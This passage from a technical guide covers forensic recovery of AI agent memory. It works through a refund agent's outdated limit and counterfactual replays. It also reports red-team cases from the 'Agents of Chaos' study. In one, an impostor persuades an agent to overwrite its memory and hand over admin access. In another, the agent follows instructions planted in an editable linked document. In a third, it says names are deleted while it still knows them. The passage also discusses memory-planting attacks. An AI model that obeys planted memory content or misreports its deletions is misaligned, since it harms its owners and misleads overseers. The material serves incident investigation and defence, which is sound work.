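Accept returns for 30 days
Ask for photos of damage
```

Over the next two days, three edits change the file:

| Time | Event | In a transcript? |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June, 09:00 | The agent reads the whole file | Yes |
| 9 June, 15:00 | The agent changes "30 days" to "14 days" | Yes |
| 10 June, 11:00 | A colleague changes "$600" to "$200" in a text editor | No |
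| 10 June, 14:32 | The agent refunds $480 | Yes |
| 10 June, 16:10 | The agent changes "$500" to "$50" | Yes |

The replay for 14:32 starts from the text of 9 June and applies one edit. It gets three lines right and one wrong:

| Line | Rebuilt for 14:32 | Actual content at 14:32 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refunds up to $500 | Refunds up to $500 |
| 2 | Ask a manager above $600 | Ask a manager above $200 |
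| 3 | Accept returns for 14 days | Accept returns for 14 days |
| 4 | Ask for photos of damage | Ask for photos of damage |

From the rebuilt file, the investigator would conclude that a $480 refund needed no manager, although the file on disk required one.

In the fifth step, the replay continues to July and still ends with "$600" in line 2, but the disk image contains "$200", so something changed the line without using the agent's file tools. If the file's modification time is 16:10 on 10 June and nobody has reset it, the change happened between the read on 9 June and that time. Line 2 could therefore have contained either figure at 14:32.

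The reconstruction of line 1 is much more certain. Edit tools of this kind usually replace an exact passage and fail if they can't find it. If OpenClaw's edit tool worked that way, the successful edit at 16:10 shows that the file contained "$500" just before. The line had the same figure on 9 June, so it could have been different at 14:32 only if someone had changed it and then changed it back.

If the agent had changed line 2 with a shell command, the transcript would contain the command but no `edit` call. A program that replays only file-tool calls would miss the change, so the investigator should also search the shell commands for the file's name.

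### What the transcripts leave out

Even a correctly recovered file doesn't prove what the model received, because OpenClaw doesn't save the full prompt it assembles. OpenClaw's *Memory overview* says `MEMORY.md` loads at the start of a session. If the refund session began at 10:00 on 10 June, the model would have started with the $600 threshold, even though the file had changed by the time the model paid the refund.

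OpenClaw may keep a list of the files it put into the prompt, with the number of characters from each. Gruber and Hilgert found that this list could be missing altogether or show only the latest state. If a list from the right time survives, a character count that doesn't match the rebuilt file reveals an error. Comparing counts wouldn't distinguish "$600" from "$200" here, because they have the same length.

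Investigators can check the transcripts against the runtime logs, since a tool call that appears in a log but not in the transcript suggests that someone altered the transcript. But OpenClaw deletes log files older than 24 hours. The version Gruber and Hilgert studied deleted them when the program started or its logging settings changed, so a machine that had run since 10 June without either event could still have that day's log. A later OpenClaw documentation page, *Logging*, gives the same 24-hour limit.

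An empty file doesn't prove much, because the same request can leave traces in different places. When researchers asked OpenClaw for a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled task and sometimes edited a file called `HEARTBEAT.md`.

Other systems may leave too little for a replay. Gruber and Hilgert compared OpenClaw with two products, using other researchers' published findings on those two. One was AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for building groups of cooperating agents. Its conversations existed only in volatile memory, and the researchers who examined it recovered no persistent memory and no structured record of tool calls. This was partly because AutoGen had deprecated its runtime logging, and partly because the researchers hadn't treated action records as a category to look for.

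The other product, the ChatGPT mobile app, stored conversations on the phone, in a SQLite database on Android and in JSON files on iOS. It stored no agent memory there, so an investigator would have to ask OpenAI for any memory the service kept.

### How later versions of OpenClaw differ

OpenClaw has changed considerably since the study, so the investigator should first find out which version was running. The configuration backups usually record the version. In July 2026, OpenClaw's documentation still described transcripts as separate files, but according to OpenClaw's *Store maintenance and retention*, they are now in a SQLite database.

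When someone deletes a session, newer versions of the software first save a compressed archive of its transcript. These archives have no age limit by default, but the software deletes the oldest ones first if an agent's session data exceeds 10 GB and freeing unused database space isn't enough. An upgraded installation may also have its original transcript files in a migration archive, which doesn't expire automatically.

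Newer versions also rewrite `MEMORY.md` without a user's request. By default, a job runs at 3 a.m. in which a model chooses what to add, merge or replace, and ordinary software writes the new file. No conversation contains this rewrite as a tool call, so a replay misses it, as it misses the colleague's edit. However, according to OpenClaw's *Dreaming*, the software saves the previous `MEMORY.md` in a database before each accepted rewrite. That complete copy is a good starting point for a replay.

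The command `openclaw memory forget` removes the saved copies that match the sessions a user selects, but according to OpenClaw's *Memory provenance and deletion*, it leaves the original transcripts in place. The transcripts may then be the only source left.

Replay software written for the old version can also reconstruct the daily notes incorrectly. Before summarizing a long conversation, newer versions prompt the agent to save anything important, and during that step the `write` tool adds to the day's note instead of replacing it. Software that treats every `write` as a replacement would drop the earlier notes from that day. The saving step also runs on a private copy of the conversation, so its calls may be missing from the main transcript.

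A newer audit ledger records what kinds of actions occurred and how they ended, but it can't fill these gaps. OpenClaw's *Provenance* says the ledger never stores prompts, arguments or filenames.

### Remnants in databases and on disks

When transcripts are missing or incomplete, old text may survive elsewhere:

| Remnant | When it survives |
|---|---|
| Backup | Someone made it while the memory existed and has kept it |
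| Deleted SQLite row | New data hasn't taken its space, and the database hasn't wiped or compacted it |
| SQLite rollback journal | The application's settings keep the file after each change |
| SQLite write-ahead log | The database is still open or closed uncleanly, and newer entries haven't overwritten the old ones |
| Replaced PostgreSQL row | The database hasn't yet reclaimed its space |
| PostgreSQL write-ahead log | The operator archives it, or the server hasn't yet reused the file |
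| Old file content in free disk space | Nothing has overwritten it, and a solid-state drive hasn't erased it |

A backup is the best of these because it contains a whole file and usually has a reliable date. In the example, a backup from 2 a.m. on 10 June would contain the $600 line. It would show that the outside edit came after that time and give the replay a later starting point.

SQLite keeps a database in one file, divided into pages that are usually 4,096 bytes long. Deleting a row normally removes the references to it but leaves most of its text. According to Pawlaszczyk's *SQLite* (2022), the software may overwrite the first four bytes of the deleted row, but an investigator can often reconstruct the rest. When the last row on a page is deleted, SQLite adds the page to the freelist, a list of pages waiting for reuse.

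Forensic software that searches only the freelist will miss single deleted rows. As Medcalf (2021) points out in *Deleted rows not in FreeList*, a thread on SQLite's forum, a page that still has other rows on it isn't free. The deleted row's space may also be overwritten.

SQLite protects changes with one of two kinds of log. A rollback journal contains copies of pages from before a change, which is what an investigator wants, but by default SQLite deletes it when the change is complete. A write-ahead log contains the changed pages, which SQLite later copies into the main file. According to SQLite's documentation, this copying starts by default when the log reaches about 1,000 pages, or 4 MB. SQLite then starts writing from the beginning of the log again, gradually overwriting the old pages.

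Each logged page includes every row on it, so changing another memory on the same page at noon on 10 June could have saved a copy of the $500 limit. But if a store receives 200 writes a day and each changes three pages, the log fills in about 40 hours, and new pages would overwrite that copy early on 12 June.

Opening the database in an ordinary viewer can start the copying and destroy old pages. Pawlaszczyk recommends a forensic tool that reads the database and its log separately without changing either. The investigator should copy both files together and work on the copies.

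The logged pages have no timestamps, but a tool can work out their order from their position and from numbers that change each time the log starts over. *SQLite Data Recovery Specification, Test Assertions and Test Cases* (2021), a standard for testing recovery tools from NIST, the US standards agency, covers this ordering among other tasks. A deleted log can sometimes be recovered too. Jung and Park developed WALRUS, which reassembles fragments of encrypted write-ahead logs from free disk space if the investigator has obtained the key some other way.

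Newer versions of OpenClaw can use PostgreSQL instead of SQLite. When a row changes, PostgreSQL writes a new copy and leaves the old one, called a dead row, until a cleanup process called vacuum reclaims the space. By default, automatic vacuum starts when the number of dead rows exceeds 50 plus 20% of the table's row count. For a store of 10,000 memories, that threshold is 2,050 dead rows, which takes about ten days to reach at 200 writes a day.

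The $500 row could therefore survive for up to ten days, depending on when the last vacuum ran. It could also disappear much sooner, because PostgreSQL sometimes clears dead rows from a nearly full page during an ordinary query. The investigator should take a snapshot of the server's disk before running any queries.

PostgreSQL's write-ahead log can also preserve old text. PostgreSQL normally copies a whole page into the log the first time the page changes after a checkpoint (a point at which the server has saved all earlier changes to its main files). The log from 16:10 may therefore contain both the $500 row and its replacement.

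### Text from deleted embeddings

Many vector indexes leave deleted embeddings in place, and these can also serve as evidence. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) stored 5,000 Wikipedia articles in the vector database ChromaDB, deleted 500, and recovered all 500 embeddings from the index file. FAISS, a search library, had no delete function for the type of index they tested, so every embedding stayed in the index. They had only indirect evidence that Weaviate, another vector database, kept deleted embeddings: its files grew after the deletion.

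Vec2Text is a model that generates text to match an embedding. When tested on 98 biographies of living people, it recovered 25.5% of the names and 46.4% of the locations. It recovered almost nothing from intensive-care notes full of medical shorthand. An investigator shouldn't rely on its output for a figure like a refund limit, because the model may produce a plausible number that was never in the memory.

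A recovered embedding is more useful for testing a guess. If the investigator has the same embedding model and settings, they can embed the candidate sentences "refunds up to $500" and "refunds up to $50" and compare each result with the recovered embedding. A near-exact match is strong evidence for that wording. If neither matches, the original sentence was probably worded differently.

### Grading what was recovered

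A report that draws on such different sources should show how firm each statement is, and three grades are enough: recorded, inferred and unknown. A statement is recorded if a source from the time contains the text and ties it to the moment in question. It is inferred if it follows from recorded text plus an assumption, which the report should state. It is unknown if there is no evidence or the evidence fits more than one answer.

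For the refund agent's file at 14:32 on 10 June, the grades would be:

| Line at 14:32 | Grade | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds up to $500 | Inferred | In the file on 9 June and just before the edit at 16:10; assumes nobody changed it and changed it back |
| Ask a manager above $600 or $200 | Unknown | $600 on 9 June, $200 on the disk, and no date for the change |
| Accept returns for 14 days | Inferred | The agent's edit on 9 June and the file on the disk; assumes no temporary change |
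| Ask for photos of damage | Inferred | The same text on 9 June and on the disk; assumes no temporary change |

None of the lines counts as recorded, because no source captured the file at 14:32. A `read` result from 14:31 with no later write would come close, but the investigator would still have to assume that nobody edited the file in the next minute. It would, however, count as a record of what the tool returned to the agent at 14:31.

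The grade applies to a text and a time together. A $500 row recovered from SQLite's freelist is a record that the database once contained the sentence, but we can't tell when unless the row includes its own dates. Text that Vec2Text generates from an embedding can be graded as inferred at best.

The investigator can also use an unknown to work out whom to ask. Line 2 changed without a tool call, so the next step is to find out who else could edit the file, and the colleague may remember making the change.

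## Investigating an action with versioned memory

Suppose the company that runs the refund agent kept numbered commits, saved versions, read records and consolidation records. In July, an auditor asks why the agent paid $480 to a customer whose limit was $50. The investigator works in this order:

1. Stop automatic consolidation and expiry.
2. Copy the stores and their histories.
3. Place the action in commit order.
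4. Retrieve the memory as of that point.
5. Compare it with the present memory.
6. Trace where the relevant memories came from.
7. Test other explanations.
8. State the finding.

The same order works with poorer records, though more of the finding will then rest on inference.

### Preserving the evidence

As with a litigation hold, the investigator has to pause consolidation, expiry and the cleanup of old versions. These often run from different places, such as a job scheduler, a database setting and a hosted service, so finding them all can take some searching.

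The agent can also overwrite evidence during its ordinary work, so it should have read-only access to its memory while the operator copies it. If the agent is still making bad payments, the operator should revoke its permission to pay, which stops the harm without changing the memory.

The copy should include the live stores, every saved version, the event log, the read and consolidation records, the vector index with its embeddings, and the session transcripts. A replay will also need some things that aren't memory, which people tend to forget: the agent's instructions, the code that assembles its prompts, its tool definitions, and the exact name of the model. The investigator then hashes the copies, notes who made them and when, and works only on duplicates.

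### Why rollback has to wait

In some systems, restoring a good memory immediately after finding a bad one destroys the evidence. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a version-control layer for agents built with Google's Agent Development Kit. At every write, ChronoMem adds an event to a log, saves a snapshot of the whole memory with a short description of the change, and moves a pointer called HEAD to the new version. The agent reads only the version that HEAD points to. To roll back, the software loads an old snapshot, moves HEAD to it and discards every later version.

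If the refund agent had used ChronoMem, an operator might have rolled its memory back to 31 May to remove the $500 sentence. The rollback would have discarded the snapshot in which that sentence first appeared, the one the agent read on 10 June, and the one with the $50 correction. The event log might still contain the writes made after 31 May. But the published rollback procedure doesn't add an entry to the log, so an investigator couldn't tell from the log that a rollback had happened.

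Discarding later versions keeps the history simple, which is reasonable in an undo feature. Su and colleagues acknowledge that ChronoMem doesn't support branches. If a system discards later versions, its operator should export the full history before rolling back. The risk of losing history is smaller in systems where a rollback adds a new version, such as Claude's memory stores and LanceDB.

ChronoMem also provides useful evidence on how to run a replay. Su and colleagues tested it in two phases. In the exposure phase, the agent took in an entire series of conversations, including those after the point it would later be rolled back to. In the rollback phase, it received a request such as "undo the update about" some fact, with no version number or date, and then had to answer questions as if the later conversations had never happened.

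These results are for Llama-3.1-8B on the LoCoMo conversation test. The F1 score measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct answer.

| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Tell the model to roll back, but leave its memory unchanged | 2.3% |
| Give it the full history and tell it to ignore the later part | 19.3% |
| Give it memories found by similarity search | 28.9% |
| Restore a snapshot with ChronoMem | 36.1% |

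The restored snapshot also came first with the other two models tested, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. All three models are small and old. A current model would probably be much better at ignoring later information when told to, but an investigator couldn't be sure that it had. A replay therefore requires giving the model a separate copy of the memory that contains nothing from after the point in question, rather than asking the live agent to answer "as if it were 10 June".

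Finding the right snapshot from a verbal request was harder than using it. ChronoMem compares the request with its descriptions of past changes, by keyword and by embedding, then reranks the matches. On LoCoMo, it chose the right version 20.5% of the time and had it among its top five candidates 38.9% of the time. Its answers still reached an F1 of 36.1%, probably because neighboring snapshots often contain the same answer. On a second benchmark, MemoryAgentBench, the paper reports that ChronoMem chose the right version 33.4% of the time in a table, but 39.4% in the text.

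Verbal descriptions of a memory state are often ambiguous. In the refund case, "before the limit changed" could mean before 5 June, when the contract changed, or before 16:10 on 10 June, when the memory changed. An investigator should select the state by its exact version ID or commit number.

### What the agent had and what the store has now

The investigator starts with the log entry for the payment, `refund-8841`. It lists one read, `r-55120`, at commit 8140. The correction at 16:10 became commit 8154, so it came after both the read and the payment, whatever the machines' clocks showed.

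An as-of query for commit 8140 then returns the old memories, and their hashes match those in the read record. Next to the present store, they look like this:

| Memory | At commit 8140 | Given to the model? | In July |
|---|---|---|---|
| `m90` | Refund limit is $500 | Yes | Refund limit is $50 |
| `m12` | Refund to the original card | Yes | Unchanged |
| `m95` | Customer reported a broken lamp | Yes | Unchanged |
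| `m20` | Ask for photos of damage | No | Unchanged |
| Note of 2 July | Did not exist | No | Ask a manager about large refunds |

As the last row shows, the agent didn't ask a manager about the $480, but nobody had stored the rule requiring this until three weeks later. Someone who reads only the live memory could mistake this for a second broken rule.

The comparison also shows that only one of the three memories the model received, the refund limit, has since changed, so the investigator should trace that one first. The unchanged memories could still be wrong, so the investigator should check them next if the limit doesn't explain the refund.

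### Planted, mistaken or badly merged

A false memory can get into a store in several ways, and each calls for a different repair:

| Explanation | What the sources show | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Outside content planted it | The claim comes from someone with no authority to make it, and no authoritative source supports it | Remove everything derived from that source, and restrict what outside content can add to memory |
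| Honest error | An authoritative source was wrong, or was right and went out of date | Correct the source, or fix the way updates reach the store |
| Bad merge | The sources are right, but the memory contains a claim that none of them supports | Merge again from the originals, and fix the consolidation job |

The memory's text may be identical in all three cases. The writer listed in its version history may also be the same, because the agent's own session often writes the memory. The investigator therefore has to follow the source links back to the original messages and documents.

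A memory can be worded confidently and still come from an unreliable source. In *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, Singh (2026) found that a system that judged reliability by wording gave a confidently phrased false memory a score of 0.96 out of 1. Singh's remedy is to score the source as well and use the lower of the two scores. If the customer's chat messages have a source score of 0.3, a refund limit that comes only from the chat can't score higher than that, however firmly the customer states it. In Singh's test, no planted memory succeeded against this method, though all of them succeeded against simpler methods.

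The method works only if the label for the original source stays with every memory derived from it. Otherwise, a summary of an outsider's message looks like the agent's own knowledge. Singh describes this kind of tracking but didn't build it. A consolidation record provides the links that the tracking needs.

When a store contains thousands of memories, software can suggest which ones to examine first. *MemAudit* replays harmful events to score the influence of each retrieved memory, then combines that score with a measure of how poorly the memory fits the rest of the store. A high rank is a reason to examine a memory but doesn't prove that anything is wrong with it, since a genuine exception, such as a special refund limit for one customer, may also fit poorly.

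Planted memories are a practical concern. *The Misattribution Gap* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) cites a Microsoft finding that 31 companies were planting memories in AI assistants. In the paper's tests, an attribution method that used only session logs wrongly identified the model as the cause of all 64 failures that resulted from a planted memory.

In the refund case, the consolidation record for 1 June lists three sources for the $500 sentence: the customer's chat message, a colleague's email and a contract page. The contract page is genuine, belongs to this customer and on that date set a $500 limit for damaged goods. The claim therefore had an authoritative source, which rules out the possibility that someone planted it. The merge dropped the words "for damaged goods", which the company should fix, but keeping them wouldn't have prevented this refund because the customer was complaining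 about a broken lamp.

The remaining possibility is that the memory was right on 1 June and out of date by 5 June. According to the contract system's log, an employee entered the new limit on the morning of 5 June, and the program that copies contract changes to the agent's memory failed that night. It didn't run successfully again until 16:10 on 10 June.

Provenance can't reveal anyone's intentions. If the $500 limit had come only from the customer's message, the customer might have lied or misremembered the contract. To conclude that the memory was planted, the investigator would need other evidence, such as the same false claim in messages to several agents.

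### Testing other explanations

An outdated memory that the model received just before a bad payment is an obvious suspect, but other explanations could fit the same facts:

| Explanation | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The store also had the $50 limit, but the search missed it | Search every memory as of commit 8140 | No $50 limit |
| The model got the $50 limit elsewhere and ignored it | Read the instructions, messages and tool results in the session | No $50 limit |
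| The agent broke a rule by not checking the contract | Read the instructions in force on 10 June | They told it to rely on memory for limits |
| Someone altered the records afterwards | Compare their hashes with the copies kept elsewhere | All match |
| The agent would have paid $480 whatever its memory contained | Replay the refund with a different memory | See below |

The agent's own explanation isn't an adequate check, because a model asked in July about an earlier payment can only construct an answer from what it receives in July. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that blaming a failure on an agent's history requires running the agent again with a different history.

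A counterfactual replay does this by running the agent again from the same point with one thing changed. The investigator rebuilds the model's full input from just before the payment, including the instructions, the conversation and the three memories. A dummy payment tool records requests without moving money. Half of the runs use the original memories, and the other half use the same memories with "$500" changed to "$50" in the refund sentence.

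Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so a single run of each kind would prove little. Suppose the investigator does 50 of each and counts the refunds above $50:

| Limit in memory | Refunds above $50 | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 46 of 50 | 92% | 81–97% |
| $50 | 3 of 50 | 6% | 2–16% |

The 46 refunds show that the reconstruction usually behaves as the agent did on 10 June. If only five of those runs had ended in a refund, the investigator should have suspected that the rebuilt input was missing something. The drop from 46 to 3 is far too large to be chance, so the limit stored in memory strongly influenced the payment.

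A correct memory would probably have prevented the actual refund, though this isn't certain. The agent paid the refund in 92% of runs with the old memory and 6% with the corrected memory. So at most 6 of every 92 refunds made with the old memory would have been paid anyway, and at least 86 (93%) depended on the outdated limit. With the least favorable end of each confidence interval, the figure is still about 80%.

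This comparison shows what a correct limit would have done. To find out whether the agent would have paid with no limit in memory, the investigator needs another 50 runs with the sentence removed. The investigator should also change an unrelated memory, such as the one about the original card. If that has a large effect too, the agent may be reacting to any change in its input.

### Which memory to change

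*DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used paired replays to find which memories had misled agents. Both runs in a pair start from the same saved state with the same model, tools, environment and random seed. In one run, a language model rewrites a single memory to remove the suspect part while keeping the harmless facts. The researchers repeat each pair three times and take the majority result. Three repeats are enough for labeling large amounts of training data, but someone investigating a single refund can do many more.

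Reading the memories an agent retrieved isn't enough to identify which one caused an action. In one example, an airline-booking agent retrieved five memories and then leaked a user's credentials. The memory that looked most suspicious was harmless, and only changing one that looked routine prevented the leak.

Pan and colleagues also trained a model to predict the result of a replay without running it. On the hardest of their three benchmarks, with agents based on GPT-5.6 Luna, the model identified 55% of the memories that caused trouble and wrongly flagged 10% of the others. Claude Opus 5, given a few examples, identified 40% at the same false-alarm rate. The trained model could help screen a live agent's memory, but it is wrong too often to support a finding about one payment.

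Changing one memory at a time can miss a cause. If two memories both give a $500 limit, the agent may still pay after the investigator corrects only one, so neither will seem to have any influence. The investigator should then correct both together. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), which looks for the step in a run that caused a failure, handles such interactions with Shapley values, which average a step's effect over different combinations of the other steps. The same calculation works for memories, although the number of combinations doubles with each added memory.

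### What a replay can't show

A replay can't recover the random choices behind the original payment. Three runs paid even with the $50 limit, and the real agent might have done the same. Fixing the random seed helps when the company runs the model itself, but many hosted models don't offer exact repeatability.

Tools cause a different problem, because the recorded tool results cover only the calls the agent made on 10 June. If the agent in a replay looks up the contract, which the original agent didn't do, there is no recorded answer, and the live system will return the contract as it stands in July. The investigator should supply the contract as it stood on 10 June. Dropping runs with unrecorded calls could distort the result, because an agent with a $50 limit and a customer demanding $480 may be more likely to look things up.

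The original model may also be unavailable, because a provider can retire it or change it without changing its name. A replay on its successor shows how the successor responds to the two limits, which is only weak evidence about the model that paid. If an investigation is likely, it's best to run the replays while the original model is still available, even if the rest of the work has to wait.

### The finding

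A finding should give each statement its own grade, since the evidence for what the store held is much stronger than the evidence for influence:

| Statement | Grade | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The contract limit was $50 from 5 June | Recorded | The contract |
| At commit 8140, the store held a $500 limit and no $50 limit | Recorded | Saved versions |
| The model received the $500 limit nine seconds before it paid | Recorded | The read record and matching hashes |
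| The failed copying program kept the new limit out of memory | Recorded | The program's log and the source of the 16:10 write |
| The refund probably wouldn't have happened with a correct memory | Inferred | The replays; assumes that the rebuilt agent behaves like the original |
| Whether the agent would have paid with no limit in memory | Unknown | No replay with the sentence removed |

The refund exceeded the contract limit because the agent followed the limit it had, which was outdated. A copying program had failed, and nobody noticed for five days. The company should repair the program, add an alert for failed runs and have the agent check the contract directly before large refunds. It should also look for other customers whose limits changed between 5 and 10 June, since the same failure may have affected them.

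### Memory records from a study of real agents

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes how twenty researchers spent two weeks testing OpenClaw agents that had their own email accounts and a shared chat server. Because the researchers staged the incidents themselves, they knew what they had done, which makes the study useful for checking what memory records can establish.

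On 11 February, a researcher posing as the owner of an agent called Ash persuaded it to replace its memory files and hand over administrative access. The *Memory Dashboard* (2026), published with the study *Agents of Chaos*, covers 707 edits to text files over 22 days and shows the full text of `MEMORY.md` at three moments. The first is from 4 February. The other two are from the session with the impostor, ten minutes apart, and in the last one the agent is still named "Amber" and the file still contains the impostor's content.

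These texts show what the file contained after each write and which session wrote it. They also help with an inconsistency in the paper, where the main text describes Ash deleting its files but a figure caption describes it modifying them. The saved texts show that Ash rewrote `MEMORY.md`, although it could have deleted the file first.

The records of the recovery are less complete. Ash got its old name back in a separate session, but the dashboard shows no overwrite of `MEMORY.md` from that session. Someone may have restored the file by hand or with a shell command, or left it as it was. Replaying the recorded edits would therefore still end with the impostor's text, even if the file had been restored. A Git commit or disk snapshot from after the recovery could show what the file contained.

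In another case, a researcher pressed Ash to delete people's names from its memory. Ash removed them from `MEMORY.md` and its daily notes and said that the record was gone, but it later showed that it still knew who the researcher was. The session's context still contained the earlier conversation, so the model kept receiving the names after Ash had deleted them from the files. An investigator who had only the file history would see what looked like evidence of a hidden copy.

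In a third case, a memory's effect changed while its text stayed the same. Ash had saved a link to a set of rules in an online document that a researcher could edit. The researcher later added harmful instructions, and Ash followed them. A version history of `MEMORY.md` would show the same link before and after the edit. The investigator would need the document's edit history, or a record of the text Ash received each time it opened the link.

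Two of the agents in the study, Doug and Mira, supplied the session logs for the web edition of *Agents of Chaos* themselves, in copies they had cleaned up and redacted (Shapira, 2026). This was practical for a website, and redaction protects people's privacy. In an investigation, though, someone other than the agent should first copy the original logs from the server and then redact a duplicate. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether the agent removed only private details or also relevant evidence.
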